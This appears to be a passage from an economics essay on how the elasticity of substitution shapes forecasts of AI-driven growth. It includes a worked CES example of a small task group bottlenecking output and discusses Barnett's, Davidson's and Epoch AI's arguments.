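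The American labour share has not stayed constant, having fallen to its lowest level since 1947, and a constant share would not prove that the elasticity of substitution (σ) is one. Energy provides better evidence that substitution grows with time, because the response to the oil shock was larger over several decades than within a year.

Davidson argues that fast-thinking AI systems could find a new way to organise AI research in days or weeks, where people would need years. If so, the long run would arrive so quickly that we might never observe the low short-run σ. He adds a toy case to show that thought can in principle replace computing power. With unlimited AI researchers, some could work through the arithmetic of a neural network in their heads, and nobody would need chips to run the experiment. He doesn't expect anyone to do this. AI researchers also run on chips themselves, so this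 would save computing power on the experiment only by using far more of it to run the researchers.

Faster thinking also helps less outside software. Planning a power station faster does not make its concrete set faster. A long-run σ that takes thirty years to apply is of little use for forecasting the next ten years, although it may be the better number for forecasting the century. Even then, a σ of one is well below what Barnett assumed for remote work. With a σ of one, a thousandfold increase in an input that earns a third of income raises output only tenfold.

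### A bottleneck too small to measure

All the objections so far suggest that past estimates understate AI's power. A published comment on Barnett's essay argues that they can also overstate it. A high σ between remote and in-person work today does not guarantee a high σ after remote work has grown a thousandfold.

Suppose that automated work earns 34% of income, most other work earns 61%, and a last group of tasks earns 5%. Automated work and most other work replace each other easily, with a σ of 5. The last group has a σ of only 0.2 with everything else. Let R be the amount of automated work, N most other work and Z the last group, all starting at one. The first two combine into a bundle M, which then combines with Z:

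M^0.8 = 0.36 R^0.8 + 0.64 N^0.8

Y^(−4) = 0.95 M^(−4) + 0.05 Z^(−4)

An economist who doesn't know about the last group measures σ between automated work and all other work. When automated work becomes 1% more plentiful, its income rises by 0.67% relative to all other income. With a constant σ, that figure is (σ−1)/σ, so the economist reports a σ of 3. The measurement is accurate. The trouble starts when it goes into a CES function:

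| Increase in automated work | Output multiplied by, if σ stays at 3 | True multiple | True income share of the last group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.31 | 1.31 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.07 | 92% |
| 100-fold | 23 | 2.11 | nearly 100% |
| 1,000-fold | 204 | 2.11 | nearly 100% |

At a thousandfold increase, M rises about 280-fold and its term in the second equation falls almost to zero. That leaves 0.05, whose inverse fourth root is 2.1. The forecast is too high by a factor of almost 100 because of tasks that initially accounted for 5% of earnings.

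When automated work has doubled, the coming bottleneck is visible in income shares but not yet in output. The last group's share has risen from 5% to about 15%, and the measured σ has fallen from 3 to about 1.3. By the time automated work has grown 2.5-fold, σ is below one. A better way to detect such bottlenecks early is therefore to look for small activities whose costs are rising much faster than everything else, rather than re-estimate one average σ.

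In the example, everyone stays in their old job. If all other workers could move into the last group and do its tasks equally well, that group would grow 20-fold and output would grow about 42-fold, which is still only a fifth of the forecast.

The comment on Barnett reaches the same result with two kinds of firm, accountants and bricklayers. Both need remote and in-person work, in different proportions, and neither can easily replace one with the other. Customers, however, switch very readily between the two kinds of firm. In one version, σ between remote and in-person work starts at about 10, the value in Barnett's high case, because so much of the response comes from customers switching. As remote work gets cheaper, nearly all customers move to the accountants, leaving almost none to switch. The accountants still need in-person work, so output levels off at about 2.3 times its original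 level, far below Barnett's 300-fold gain.

The size of the gap depends on details that national averages don't show. In another version, σ also starts close to 10, but the accountants need hardly any in-person work, and output still rises about 50-fold. The comment adds that the pandemic probably made σ look too high, because the tasks that moved online were the ones best suited to online work and because heavy government spending held up output in the same months.

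None of this shows that such a bottleneck exists, and for the same reason past data can fail to reveal a way around one. Suppose a product costs $100 to make, with $40 of machine services and $60 of labour, and σ between the two is 0.5. A fully automated method also exists, but nobody uses it because it needs $200 of machine services. As machines get cheaper, firms first behave exactly as a σ of 0.5 predicts. When the price of machine services has fallen by 65%, both methods cost $70, and below that price firms switch to the automated one. Every observation up to that point supports the forecast that labour will keep the cost above $36 however cheap machines become, but the forecast is wrong because the automated method uses no labour.

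An average σ can thus be too high or too low for a large change, and we could not learn which by estimating the average more precisely. We would need to know which tasks are hard to do without, and the comment recommends research on that question.

### What depends on σ and what on the spread of automation

Several of these disputes are only partly about σ. Whether a thousandfold extrapolation is legitimate, what the growth of computing power since 2012 implies, and whether a small group of tasks could hold back the rest are questions about the value of σ and how it changes with the mix of inputs. The argument that older machines could not do cognitive work is mostly about which tasks machines do at a given time (the automated set). The choice of methods affects both, since a firm that moves customer support to the web automates some tasks and no longer needs others.

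Evidence about what AI can do is mostly relevant to the set of automated tasks. For example, the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic suggests that machines have taken over much of the coding there. Economists who date automation from records that end in 2023 cannot have captured this change. That is a good reason to doubt that the set of automated tasks will keep growing at its historical pace.

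The same rise is much weaker evidence about σ, because it doesn't show how much of a firm's other work cheap code can replace. Kwa could derive a lower limit on σ from the rise only by making assumptions about how researchers divide their time. Measuring σ properly would require data on prices and quantities.

A list of AI's abilities also overstates how much of a job AI has automated if the employer has to check every answer. When Anthropic accounted for Claude's failures, its estimate of AI's effect on productivity growth fell by at least a third.

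The two questions are partly linked, because σ can affect how fast automation spreads. In *Data-Driven Automation*, machines improve at a task as they accumulate data from doing it. When σ between tasks is low, the tasks with little data become bottlenecks, so firms put more capital into them, which produces more data. If σ is low enough relative to how quickly the returns to data diminish, every task is eventually automated, whatever the initial stock of data. This result assumes that machines can learn any task from enough data.

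Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* discusses GATE, a simulation of AI investment, automation and growth. Large accelerations in growth came more easily than its developers had expected, although sceptics often cite Baumol's effect as a major constraint. Epoch AI treats this as a qualitative lesson rather than a prediction, which is sensible because the model's results depend on how fast automation proceeds.

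Some tasks may never be automated, because customers want a person to do them. People watch athletes partly because they are human, so a faster robot would not replace them. Whether this limits growth depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution. If people will accept more of other things in place of more live sport, output can keep rising without it. Otherwise, sport will take a growing share of income, however capable machines become.
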